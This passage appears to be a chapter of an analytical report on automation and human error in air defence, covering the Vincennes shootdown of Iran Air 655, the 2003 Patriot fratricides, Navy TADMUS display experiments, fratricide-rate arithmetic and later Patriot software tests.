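Military and civil aircraft both answer IFF queries in Mode 3, but only military aircraft answer in Mode 2. Flight 655 sent a Mode 3 code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit, and the tapes show no other reply from it.

The identification supervisor saw the Mode 2 reply on a separate device, which received replies from one chosen distance. When he selected the airliner's track, the device set this zone, called the range gate, at the airliner's position, but the gate did not move with the aircraft. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds, in which an aircraft at 270 knots covers nearly 7 miles. By then the device was still set to receive replies from Bandar Abbas, not the airliner.

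The Vincennes briefly received a Mode 2 identification reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The Fogarty report concludes that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent it, because layers of air over the Gulf that day were carrying radio signals unusually far, an effect called ducting. Nobody has established which aircraft sent it. When another operator challenged the airliner again, he got only a Mode 3 reply, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

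When the track appeared, the identification supervisor checked a list of commercial flights and found no match. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018) blames the darkness of the control room, a time-zone difference and the airliner's late departure. The ships had received their first list of airline schedules only five days earlier. Checking aircraft against a timetable was a poor safeguard in any case, because it makes every late airliner look suspicious.

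The pilot of Flight 655 never answered the radio warnings. He was busy with the climb and with air traffic control, and he may not have been listening to the distress frequency. If he was, he had to work out from the course, speed and position given in the warnings that they were meant for him. The Vincennes crew could have addressed him by his transponder code, which he had set himself and which Aegis had recorded from the start.

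### Why the crew believed it was diving

When the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported on the command channel that its altitude was falling, though it was climbing the whole time. Twenty to thirty seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. Three other crew members also believed the airliner was descending, but they may have got the idea from the coordinator.

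The Fogarty team suggested that the coordinator had read out distances that others took for altitudes, or had mixed up the two figures on his own screen. This is plausible because the airliner was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away. An operator who called out "twelve, eleven, ten" would have been reporting the distance correctly, but anyone expecting altitudes in thousands of feet would have thought the airliner was diving.

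Two details in the Fogarty report support this explanation, although the report doesn't draw the connection. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the coordinator had reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate that misread distances would produce. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

Rogers had another explanation, which Dotterway set out in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992) after interviewing him. Ships in a group share tracks over a radio data link and refer to each aircraft by a four-digit number. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides, which detected it at almost the same time, numbered it 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It did this automatically, without alerting the operators.

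Another American ship then happened to give the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman. A British warship joined the data link and brought that track with it. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. By his account, someone typed the airliner's old number and read out the A-6's data, which showed a jet descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen would have brought up the airliner's own data.

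The tapes confirm that this second aircraft existed. At 10:22, a Vincennes operator selected track number 4474 for five seconds and got data on an aircraft 110 miles to the southeast, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The Fogarty report lists this event but denies that any track numbers crossed over, on the grounds that no two aircraft held the number 4131 at once. That doesn't address Rogers's account, in which 4474 passed from one aircraft to another.

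Rogers's explanation also accounts for the speed of about 445 knots that some of the crew remembered. The airliner's recorded speed never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit, and confusing distance with altitude would not explain the difference.

The timing, however, makes it unlikely that the A-6 caused all the false reports. Track 4474 disappeared from Vincennes's system no later than about 10:23:45, 40 seconds after the operator selected it. The coordinator's reports of a descent began at about that moment or later. A full readout of the A-6's data would also have shown that it was 110 miles away.

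Dotterway plotted the altitudes, distances and times in the crew's testimony and concluded that they described two aircraft, which would make stress less important than the Navy thought. But this analysis depends on the crew's memories. One altitude, 7,800 feet, recurs in the testimony, and the Fogarty team found that the airliner had passed through it while falling, 33 seconds after the first missile hit. At least one crew member had apparently remembered that altitude as coming before the launch. Rogers also reviewed the thesis's account of his argument, so the thesis is not an independent check on it.

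Both explanations could be true. An answer about the A-6 could have first suggested a descent at 20 miles, and misheard distances could have reinforced the idea. The tapes are not enough to settle the matter, because they did not preserve what Rogers and his senior officers selected on their consoles.

### What the displays left out

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every track's position, course and speed on a map, along with any label an operator had typed, but they could not show altitude.

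Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console, and nothing showed whether it was rising or falling. To find out, an officer had to read the number, remember it and read it again. The airliner was climbing at about 1,800 feet a minute, so the number rose by only 600 to 900 feet in the 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and Rogers's decision.

Flight 655's altitude was also hard to interpret. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), officers generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat. Flight 655 was between these heights for its last two minutes. In that range, whether an aircraft is climbing or descending is a better sign of the pilot's intentions than its height.

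The large screens labelled Flight 655 an "F-14" because an operator had mistakenly typed that beside its track. They also showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the air corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was about 3.4 miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers counted the distance against it because earlier airliners had kept closer to the centreline. A shaded band showing the corridor's full width would have made the airliner's position look normal.

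The shared screens did not show altitude, so officers passed it on by voice. The main internal channel was so overloaded that the crew had to keep switching to a second one.

Rogers had also reorganised his air defence team for the Gulf. He put his most experienced air defence officer beside him, but that officer also had to talk to other commands by radio. A less experienced officer, who had not completed the qualification for the post, took over coordinating the operators who tracked aircraft. Crist thought this had removed a second check on the operators' reports.

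### Operator error or a design fault

The Fogarty report says that Aegis performed excellently and "functioned as designed". It adds that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. It attributes the false reports largely to stress, fixation on one task and unconscious distortion of data. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy, who arrived after the formal hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that once the coordinator was certain an F-14 was attacking, his mind may have rejected whatever did not fit.

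Crist put much of the blame on the experienced air defence officer beside Rogers. The officer had a readout in front of him but passed on the reports without looking at it. He testified that he had reacted to people he trusted rather than to data. Crist gave him a letter of censure, which Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci later withdrew.

A system can work as designed and still be poorly designed. Hutchins and colleagues argue that complex military information systems often add to the operator's burden because designers have not accounted for the limits of human memory and attention. On Vincennes, the IFF device remained set to receive signals from the airport after the airliner had left, the computer reassigned a track number without an alert, and the crew had to work out an altitude trend from memory because the displays did not show it. Stress may explain why nobody caught the resulting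 errors, but it did not cause these design problems.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Aegis system had performed as designed but recommended more "human engineering" of its displays. He thought vital data should appear on the large screens so that officers did not have to look back and forth.

A better display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have treated it the same way because it was flying straight towards the ship from a military airfield, ignoring warnings, during a battle. Crowe also doubted that the reports of a descent had determined Rogers's decision. Crist disagreed and wrote that the last report may have been pivotal.

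The judgment of David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides, is evidence against Crowe's view. Sides was about 18 miles away with a less advanced radar, and Carlson judged the aircraft harmless. He saw it climbing steadily and detected none of the radar signals an F-14 might give off. He also illuminated it with his missile radar, expecting a fighter to react, but the aircraft did not. Vincennes's crew detected no radar signals either, but Rogers reasoned that an F-14 could fly with its radar off.

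Carlson had an easier decision, because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight. He also did not pass his correct identification of the aircraft to Rogers. According to Cox, he assumed that Vincennes's Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than his own.

### The ship's position and conduct

The official account treats the shortage of time as beyond the crew's control, but critics reply that Rogers helped cause it by sailing into the fight. Cox, a retired admiral who directs the Navy's history office, writes that Vincennes had crossed into Iranian territorial waters while chasing the gunboats. The first public version of the Fogarty report left this out. Crowe told a press conference that the ship had been in international waters, but later publicly admitted that this was wrong.

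A superior had already ordered Vincennes back towards its assigned station that morning, but Rogers reversed course when his helicopter reported gunfire. According to Cox, the gunboats had fired about ten rounds in front of the helicopter, probably as a warning, and were not attacking merchant ships at the time. The task force commander approved Rogers's request to fire on the boats without knowing that the cruiser was inside Iranian waters.

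Other captains in the area thought Rogers's aggressiveness had put him in a position where he had to defend himself. According to Cox, film shot by a Navy camera team aboard shows confusion, shouting and cheering among the crew. This criticism weakens the official conclusion that Rogers acted prudently, because Fogarty judged the decision to fire mainly by what Rogers believed in the last few minutes. It doesn't show that anyone knowingly shot down an airliner, though many Iranians believe this. Changing the displays would not have corrected the earlier decision to enter Iranian waters.

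### What the Navy recommended and what it changed

Fogarty recommended no punishment and no change to the rules of engagement. He wanted the Navy to consider adding altitude to Aegis's large screens and to find a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Fogarty also proposed more realistic training, including some live missile exercises in which target drones would fly like airliners, with civil transponder codes, close to simulated enemies. These exercises would test whether a crew could hold fire as well as hit a target. Vincennes's crew had practised against missiles, fast boats and attacking aircraft, but the Navy sent the cruiser out early, so the crew missed two exercises designed for ships bound for the region.

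Senior officers rejected some of the recommendations. Fogarty wanted warnings to include the aircraft's transponder code, so that a pilot would know which aircraft the ship meant. Crist turned this down because he considered the local commander's revised wording adequate.

Carlucci approved the amended report in August 1988. He told a press briefing that the investigation would lead to modified displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty had asked only for a study of stress, which would consider whether a psychological profile for such jobs was possible.

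Eight years after the shootdown, and despite an announcement of new equipment, ordinary ship displays still lacked one of the simplest remedies, an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) described such an arrow in a laboratory prototype, but officers using conventional systems still had to infer the trend. Meanwhile, the developers of the Patriot missile system neglected the Vincennes case.

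### The TADMUS experiments

The recommendation for research had a clearer result, a Navy programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The Navy started it in response to Vincennes and to the attack on USS Stark, whose captain had held fire against the attacking aircraft. The programme covered displays and training. The training work led to a self-paced course that sailors could take on board ship, which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe.

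In the first tests, experienced officers used ordinary displays in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. They confused track numbers, for instance remembering 7003 as 7033. They mixed up climbing and descending aircraft and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Some kept their first judgement of a threat regardless of new information.

These mistakes closely resemble those on Vincennes, even though nobody was shooting at the officers in the simulator. This is evidence that combat stress alone didn't cause the shootdown. But the researchers had made the scenarios crowded, ambiguous and fast, so the tests don't show how often such mistakes happen at sea.

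The officers mostly interpreted events by matching them to past experience. They did this in 87 percent of the exchanges about what was happening and built a new explanation in only 12 percent, according to an earlier analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite. Matching is fast, but it can go wrong when an airliner resembles the attack that a crew expects.

The prototype display supported both ways of thinking and left the decision to the officers. One panel plotted an aircraft's height against its distance from the ship and traced its past path, so a climb appeared as a rising line. It also showed the reach of each side's weapons. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current identification, and the assumptions it required. To call an aircraft a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume it was carrying a weapon.

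The researchers then tested an earlier version of the prototype with eight expert teams, each built around a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons. Each team played four scenarios, two with only its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the important aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the important ones had become obvious. The teams were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking each other for basic data. The number of aircraft and ships they warned or illuminated with radar did not change.

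The teams also tended to question unclear orders more often when they had the prototype, including orders with a wrong track number, though the difference was not statistically significant. Such questions could have exposed a mix-up over track number 4474.

The experiment compared the whole prototype with ordinary equipment, so it can't show how much an altitude plot or a trend arrow would help alone. Its measures of success also favoured finding and answering threats, and did not include how often a team fired on a harmless aircraft. The officers thought the panel of evidence for and against would help them avoid shooting at friendly or neutral aircraft, but the experiment did not measure whether the prototype reduced this kind of mistake, which killed the people on Flight 655.

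## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot computers twice mislabeled friendly aircraft and the crews acted on the labels, whereas the crew of Vincennes, fifteen years earlier, had misread correct data from their computers. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aviators in all. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar.

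A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers, and a van from which two people run the engagements. A battalion headquarters directs a group of batteries. In Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

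No Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, and UPI (2003) quoted Phil Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, asking why Patriots were targeting any aircraft at all. The crews thought they were firing at missiles. One crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, and the other's showed a ballistic missile.

### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war, but Patriot watches a lower and much busier part of the sky. Hawley worked on early studies suggesting that the logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance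 to crews was not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step. The Army came away very confident in the system, though analysts later disputed how many Scuds it had hit.

Patriots shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, though Hawley heard of close calls. The lack of shootdowns was weak evidence that the computer could tell friendly aircraft from missiles because, according to UPI, the batteries were on "weapons hold". This is the strictest firing status and allows a shot only in self-defence or on a specific order.

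### The Tornado and the isolated battery

The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, which was still 22 March in Britain. Its pilot had just begun descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At about 17,900 feet, the jet's flight path met the Patriot computer's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming directly at them. They queried it by IFF, got no reply and fired.

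FlightGlobal reports that the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks and fired when the jet was 25 kilometres away. The battery had intercepted an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which probably strengthened the crew's trust in the computer.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. According to the Ministry of Defence, the missing equipment kept the crew from seeing the wider air picture, which would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly jet whose transponder was not working. It may also have made it harder for them to get the Mode 1 codes.

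One late shipment therefore weakened two safeguards that seem independent. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the encrypted Mode 4 reply was the only means of identification left. The fault in the Tornado removed that too.

Planners could have lowered the risk without changing the Patriot. The Tornado's pilot followed the published speed and height procedures for returning aircraft. If planners had written those procedures with the batteries' positions and missile range in mind, the Tornado might have taken another route.

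It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The British board put it at about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting weapons to their users, puts it at less than ten seconds and does not explain the difference. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time before the supposed missile arrived and the time left for the decision.

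The difference matters because the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, if the crew had waited. If they had a minute to decide, they could have waited for part of it, but if they had only ten seconds, they could hardly have waited at all.

Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of the Patriot, doubted the official account. He said in The Register's *Patriot missile* that the battery's data recorder had apparently not been running, so nobody could be certain that the crew had queried the Tornado properly. The board found no firm evidence of an IFF reply at any point in the mission, which weakens his objection because it suggests the fault was in the jet.

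Postol's other question, how a computer could confuse the Tornado with an anti-radiation missile, is harder to answer. The Tornado was flying below the speed of sound, while the American HARM, which he called the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre, flies at about twice the speed of sound. Broad criteria could explain the confusion if they also covered slow missiles, but the published British summary gives no speed limits.

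The American and British governments emphasised different causes. US Central Command said that a failure in the Tornado's transponder had led the Patriot to misidentify it, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the jet, and listed the transponder among several contributory factors.

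### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

On 24 or 25 March (accounts differ), an American F-16 pilot learned that a ground radar had targeted the jet. The pilot assumed that the radar was Iraqi and fired an anti-radiation missile at it, but it was a Patriot radar, and the missile damaged it. Robert Riggs, a television reporter with the Patriot unit, saw a white flash. He and everyone around him thought that Iraqi mortars were hitting them.

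StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. The software apparently received the F-16's IFF reply, identified the aircraft as friendly and did not fire. If so, the pilot's main protection from the unattended battery was a working transponder. StrategyPage gives no source for its account, but UPI cites a Washington Post report that the crew was under cover and the system on automatic.

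The pilot's mistake resembled that of the crew who shot down the Tornado. Both had a sensor showing something an enemy would do and no reliable way to check who was doing it.

If Postol was right about the HARM, the rule that allowed batteries to fire in self-defence protected them against a weapon that only their own side had. The British board's reference to a "known threat from Iraq" suggests that its members thought otherwise.

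### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby to allow a second look at each target before firing. The rest of the system stayed in automatic mode. A British commander said publicly that there was now "no danger of inadvertent engagement", but a Patriot battery shot down a second friendly aircraft less than two weeks later.

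Standby worked as a safeguard only while it lasted. The table shows what happens to a track that the computer has decided to engage.

| Control mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No shot | Shot only if a person approves |
| Automatic | No shot | Shot unless a person stops it |

On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile to their command post. The tactical director coordinating them from there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a possible shot and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

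Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk as wingman to his squadron commander. UPI reported that he died six seconds after radioing that he had seen two missiles launch.

The order to get ready was ambiguous because commanders had added the standby rule without changing the control mode. In automatic mode, an order to get ready amounted to an order to fire. Semi-automatic mode would have made firing a separate action and given the director another chance to look.

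Official and expert accounts differ on what the computers had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators at both batteries and the command post had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that the published summary did not explain why. Hawley's 2007 review also described a misclassified jet, but in 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false track at an empty point in the sky. In that account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker to find the supposed missile and found White's jet.

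White's father asked UPI why, with two jets flying together, neither one's transponder had prevented the attack. The false-track account would help to explain this, because a query aimed at empty sky would normally get no reply, even if nearby transponders were working well.

If the same interference affected both radars, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it did not independently confirm the first.

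Better criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles could have saved the Tornado but would not have helped White. Preventing his shootdown called for a way to detect false tracks and a clear separation between preparing to fire and firing.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and based on hindsight, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do.

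The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get approval first, so Hawley considered the Patriots effectively out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for them to stop, so the new rule was not tested against an attack. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

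### How a rare error became 18 percent of engagements

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat, and Patriots shot down two of its aircraft, or about one for every 20,500 sorties. But American batteries carried out only eleven engagements in that time. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that Hawley calls unacceptable.

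Both figures are correct. The chance that a flight would end in fratricide was small, and that is the risk a pilot cares about. But nearly one in five of the objects the computer selected as targets were friendly, which is the rate the crew in the van needs to know.

Let *N* be the number of friendly flights and *e* the chance that one of them leads to a mistaken engagement. Let *M* be the number of enemy missiles that a battery should engage and *d* the chance that it does. The expected share of engagements that hit friends is then roughly

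*Ne* / (*Ne* + *Md*).

At an error rate of 1 in 20,500, 41,000 flights would lead to two mistaken engagements. With all nine missiles also engaged, 2 of the 11 engagements, or 18 percent, would be against friendly aircraft. The next table shows how this share changes with the error rate when traffic stays at its 2003 level.

| Errors per friendly flight | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of all engagements |
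|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 451,000 | 0.09 | 1% |

Engineers would have had to make errors about 22 times rarer to bring the share of mistaken engagements down to 1 percent. But the same computer would have looked almost perfect in the war it was designed for. If that war had involved 1,000 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the 2003 error rate would have led to about 0.05 mistaken engagements and 1,000 correct ones.

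The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to missile engagements at 4,000 to 1. It also pointed out that about 60 batteries could each have detected many of the 41,000 flights, creating potentially millions of chances for error. That figure is an upper limit, because most flights never came near most batteries.

The figure of nine missiles includes only those that Patriots engaged. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to an Army command's history that the Arms Control Association examined. Some of the other 14 were out of range, and Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that crews did not fire at six because of where they were going to land. Even with all 23 included, friendly flights outnumbered missiles by nearly 1,800 to 1.

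Two accidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the errors were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000 flights. They may well not have been independent, because an isolated battery or a source of interference endangers every aircraft that passes while the problem lasts.

The average also combines two labels with very different records. Patriots fired at ten tracks labelled as ballistic missiles, nine of which were ballistic missiles. The only track they fired at that was labelled as an anti-radiation missile was actually the Tornado.

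No practical test could have measured an error this rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below 1 in 20,500, testers would have needed about 61,500 friendly passes without a mistake, 50 percent more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign. Testers can still find such errors by creating the conditions that cause them, such as failed transponders, lost communications and interference.

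### The warnings before the war

Testers had created some of those conditions years earlier. In a 1988 exercise called Green Flag, the military jammed IFF and radio while fighters strayed into areas reserved for missiles. Patriot batteries "fired" on friendly aircraft 50 percent of the time. With IFF working again, the figure fell to 6 percent, according to a Marine officer's thesis that UPI describes. In a 1993 test, attempts to coordinate aircraft and missiles in the same airspace led to what the National Research Council called unacceptably high levels of simulated fratricide.

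One simulation suggested that if Patriot crews waited 60 seconds before firing, fratricide would fall by 86 percent without letting more hostile aircraft through. In the simulation, friendly aircraft strayed from their expected paths for 30 to 79 seconds while in Patriot range, while hostile aircraft did so for at least 90. The delay would not protect friendly aircraft that strayed for more than a minute.

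In that form, it would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because a crew that believes a missile is coming cannot wait a minute. The simulation covered aircraft that might be enemies, not aircraft that the computer had misidentified as missiles.

Hawley found that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers looked for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence, but software upgrades did not fully correct the errors. Training and operating procedures did not account for the test results either, and crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

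Developers and testers assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but nobody had tested this assumption. In principle, it would have been simple to give ordinary crews a mix of correct and false labels and count how many of the false ones they rejected.

People sometimes caught false tracks during the war. Riggs described spurious ballistic missiles appearing on the screens, and friendly aircraft that the system labelled as missiles. The Register quotes his account of a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, running into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!" This is only one anecdote, but in it the technician intervened rather than the soldiers at the screens.

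### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board listed three shortfalls. The first was that Mode 4 IFF, which identifies friendly aircraft, had performed "very poorly". The board said this was no surprise, since many training exercises had shown the same problem, but it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second was that Patriot batteries, radar planes and Aegis ships did not share their data well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone". The third was that the Patriot was too automatic for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and its operators had been trained to trust it.

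A Mode 4 exchange can fail because of a fault in either the aircraft or the Patriot's equipment. British investigators traced the Tornado's failure to reply to a problem on the jet. But the Patriot's IFF equipment sat low on its radar vehicle, where soldiers sometimes kicked it, and UPI found an Army maintenance leaflet that used a cartoon radar to ask them to keep their feet away.

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory why Patriot crews had shown a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation". He wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than another reconstruction of them. For the resulting study, Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

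The team traced the shootdowns to decisions made over many years. Designers had automated one function after another and left operators with whatever remained, without checking whether people could do it. The job gradually changed from running the engagement to supervising a computer, but the Army kept training soldiers with drills. Crews who were good at the drills believed they were ready for combat. Personnel rules then put inexperienced soldiers in the control van and the battalion command post, where engagement decisions were made.

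Hawley was not neutral, because he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the study supported that warning. But the British board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board independently recommended more human control.

Human factors do not account for everything. A perfectly trained crew would still have had a wrong symbol on the screen, no IFF reply and little time. Better training could have made the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado more doubtful, but they could have identified the aircraft only with a working data link or transponder.

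### The remedies and the PDB-6 test

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. These measures would have revealed the fault that the check before engine start had missed. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF also planned to fit newer IFF equipment to its Tornado GR4 fleet by mid-2007.

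The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more awareness and control of engagements by changing the software and displays and by training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". It also recommended creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and fixing Mode 4, the system used to identify friendly aircraft.

The Army put many of its changes into a software version called Post-Deployment Build 6, or PDB-6. PDB-6 came with a fire coordination centre at the battalion command post, which would take over the decision to shoot from the two people in the van. The centre was modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. A larger team with more information might notice an error that two people would miss, but it would also need time to talk, and a mistake could spread through it, as one had in the crowded control room of the Vincennes. The Army therefore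 had to find out whether the new centre improved decisions and whether it made them fast enough.

The test of PDB-6 took place in the second half of 2006, and Hawley's team evaluated how the soldiers performed. The team had become worried during the months of preparation, when the unit completed its training events but the soldiers did not reach the required level of skill. During the test, simulated fratricides like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

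These results do not prove that the new software was at fault, because when a poorly trained crew fires on a friendly aircraft in a test, evaluators cannot easily separate the crew's contribution from the machine's. But soldiers would use the software in war, and the combination was still unsafe.

According to Hawley, the test treated human performance as secondary because the Army's rules classed it under "supportability", along with other things a weapon needs to keep running, rather than under system performance. Testers measured the hardware and software but relied mainly on questionnaires to assess the operators. Questionnaires are a poor way to find out what operators missed, because those new to a system often do not know. For example, an operator who wrongly trusts a label will probably report that the display was clear.

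Test planners also restricted or rewrote events when crews could not cope. This kept the test moving but removed the situations most likely to reveal a dangerous mistake. The US Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, calls an event a "hollow test" if it meets the requirement to hold a test but adds no knowledge about the system.

The Army's procedures made technical faults easier to correct than human ones. When a test found an equipment fault, the programme manager had to submit a plan for fixing it, and an independent evaluator tracked the progress. The evaluator could only report a lack of soldier skill to the training commands, which did not have to respond. The Army's evaluation centre concluded that the PDB-6 software required more of its operators than the training standard provided. The request to release the software still mostly did not address the human problems,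 and Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support the request on the promise of later fixes.

### What changed after PDB-6

The next version, PDB-6.5, still misclassified some targets in ground tests in 2009 and engaged some it should have left alone. In 2015, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that the version after that, PDB-7, performed better against some threats and worse against others. In its 2017 review, DOT&E wrote that PDB-8 had engaged all five of its targets, but that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. It had found the same training problem in the tests of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7.

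By 2017, Hawley saw improvements. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, which he considered perhaps the most important change. It had also added oversight to the firing decision and included incidents like those of 2003 in training, where instructors taught soldiers how to question the computer's classification. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

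The Pentagon was already developing Mode 5, a successor to Mode 4, when the Defense Science Board heard a briefing on it in February 2004. A more reliable encrypted reply reduces the number of friendly aircraft that fail to answer, but it cannot help an aircraft whose transponder has lost power, as the Tornado's probably had, or correct a false track where there is no aircraft.

The Army's newer Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) more directly addresses the problem of isolated batteries. It connects radars and launchers that used to work mainly within their own units, giving crews a shared air picture. A radar elsewhere could then show that a supposed missile was a jet, or that nothing was there. In 2007, Hawley was already listing an integrated battle command system among the expected improvements.

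But this helps only when the network is running, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had not received its communications equipment. Combining data from several radars can also introduce errors, such as the wrongly matched tracks in the PDB-6 test.

### Why the Army kept automatic mode

Neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board wanted to abolish automatic mode. In a large attack, several ballistic missiles can arrive together, and operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. Hawley treats that insistence as trusting the computer too little, the opposite of the mistake made in 2003.

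The Patriots' record against missiles in 2003 partly supports the argument. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. But these missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight, and nine in 30 days was far from a mass attack. The record shows that Patriot could hit them, but not that a crew approving each shot would have failed.

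Firing on a ballistic missile label was also a reasonable policy on average, since nine of the ten labels were correct. At that accuracy, the expected-loss rule given earlier favors firing if letting a missile through is more than about a ninth as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Commanders who feared chemical warheads would have thought it much worse than that. The rule does not support firing on the anti-radiation label, which was wrong the only time a crew acted on it.

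The batteries that killed White were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, a natural compromise that requires approval to fire at anything else. A Pentagon official told UPI in 2003 that crews could "create a fence so no aircraft can be a target". But White's jet had been falsely labeled a ballistic missile, so a rule that relied on that label could not protect him.

To keep the speed of automatic fire, designers would need a second check that is also automatic, such as requiring an independent sensor to confirm the incoming missile before the battery fires. Other sensors observed at least eight of the nine real engagements in 2003, but the communication links needed to send such data to a battery within seconds did not yet exist.

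## The South African anti-aircraft gun accident, 2007

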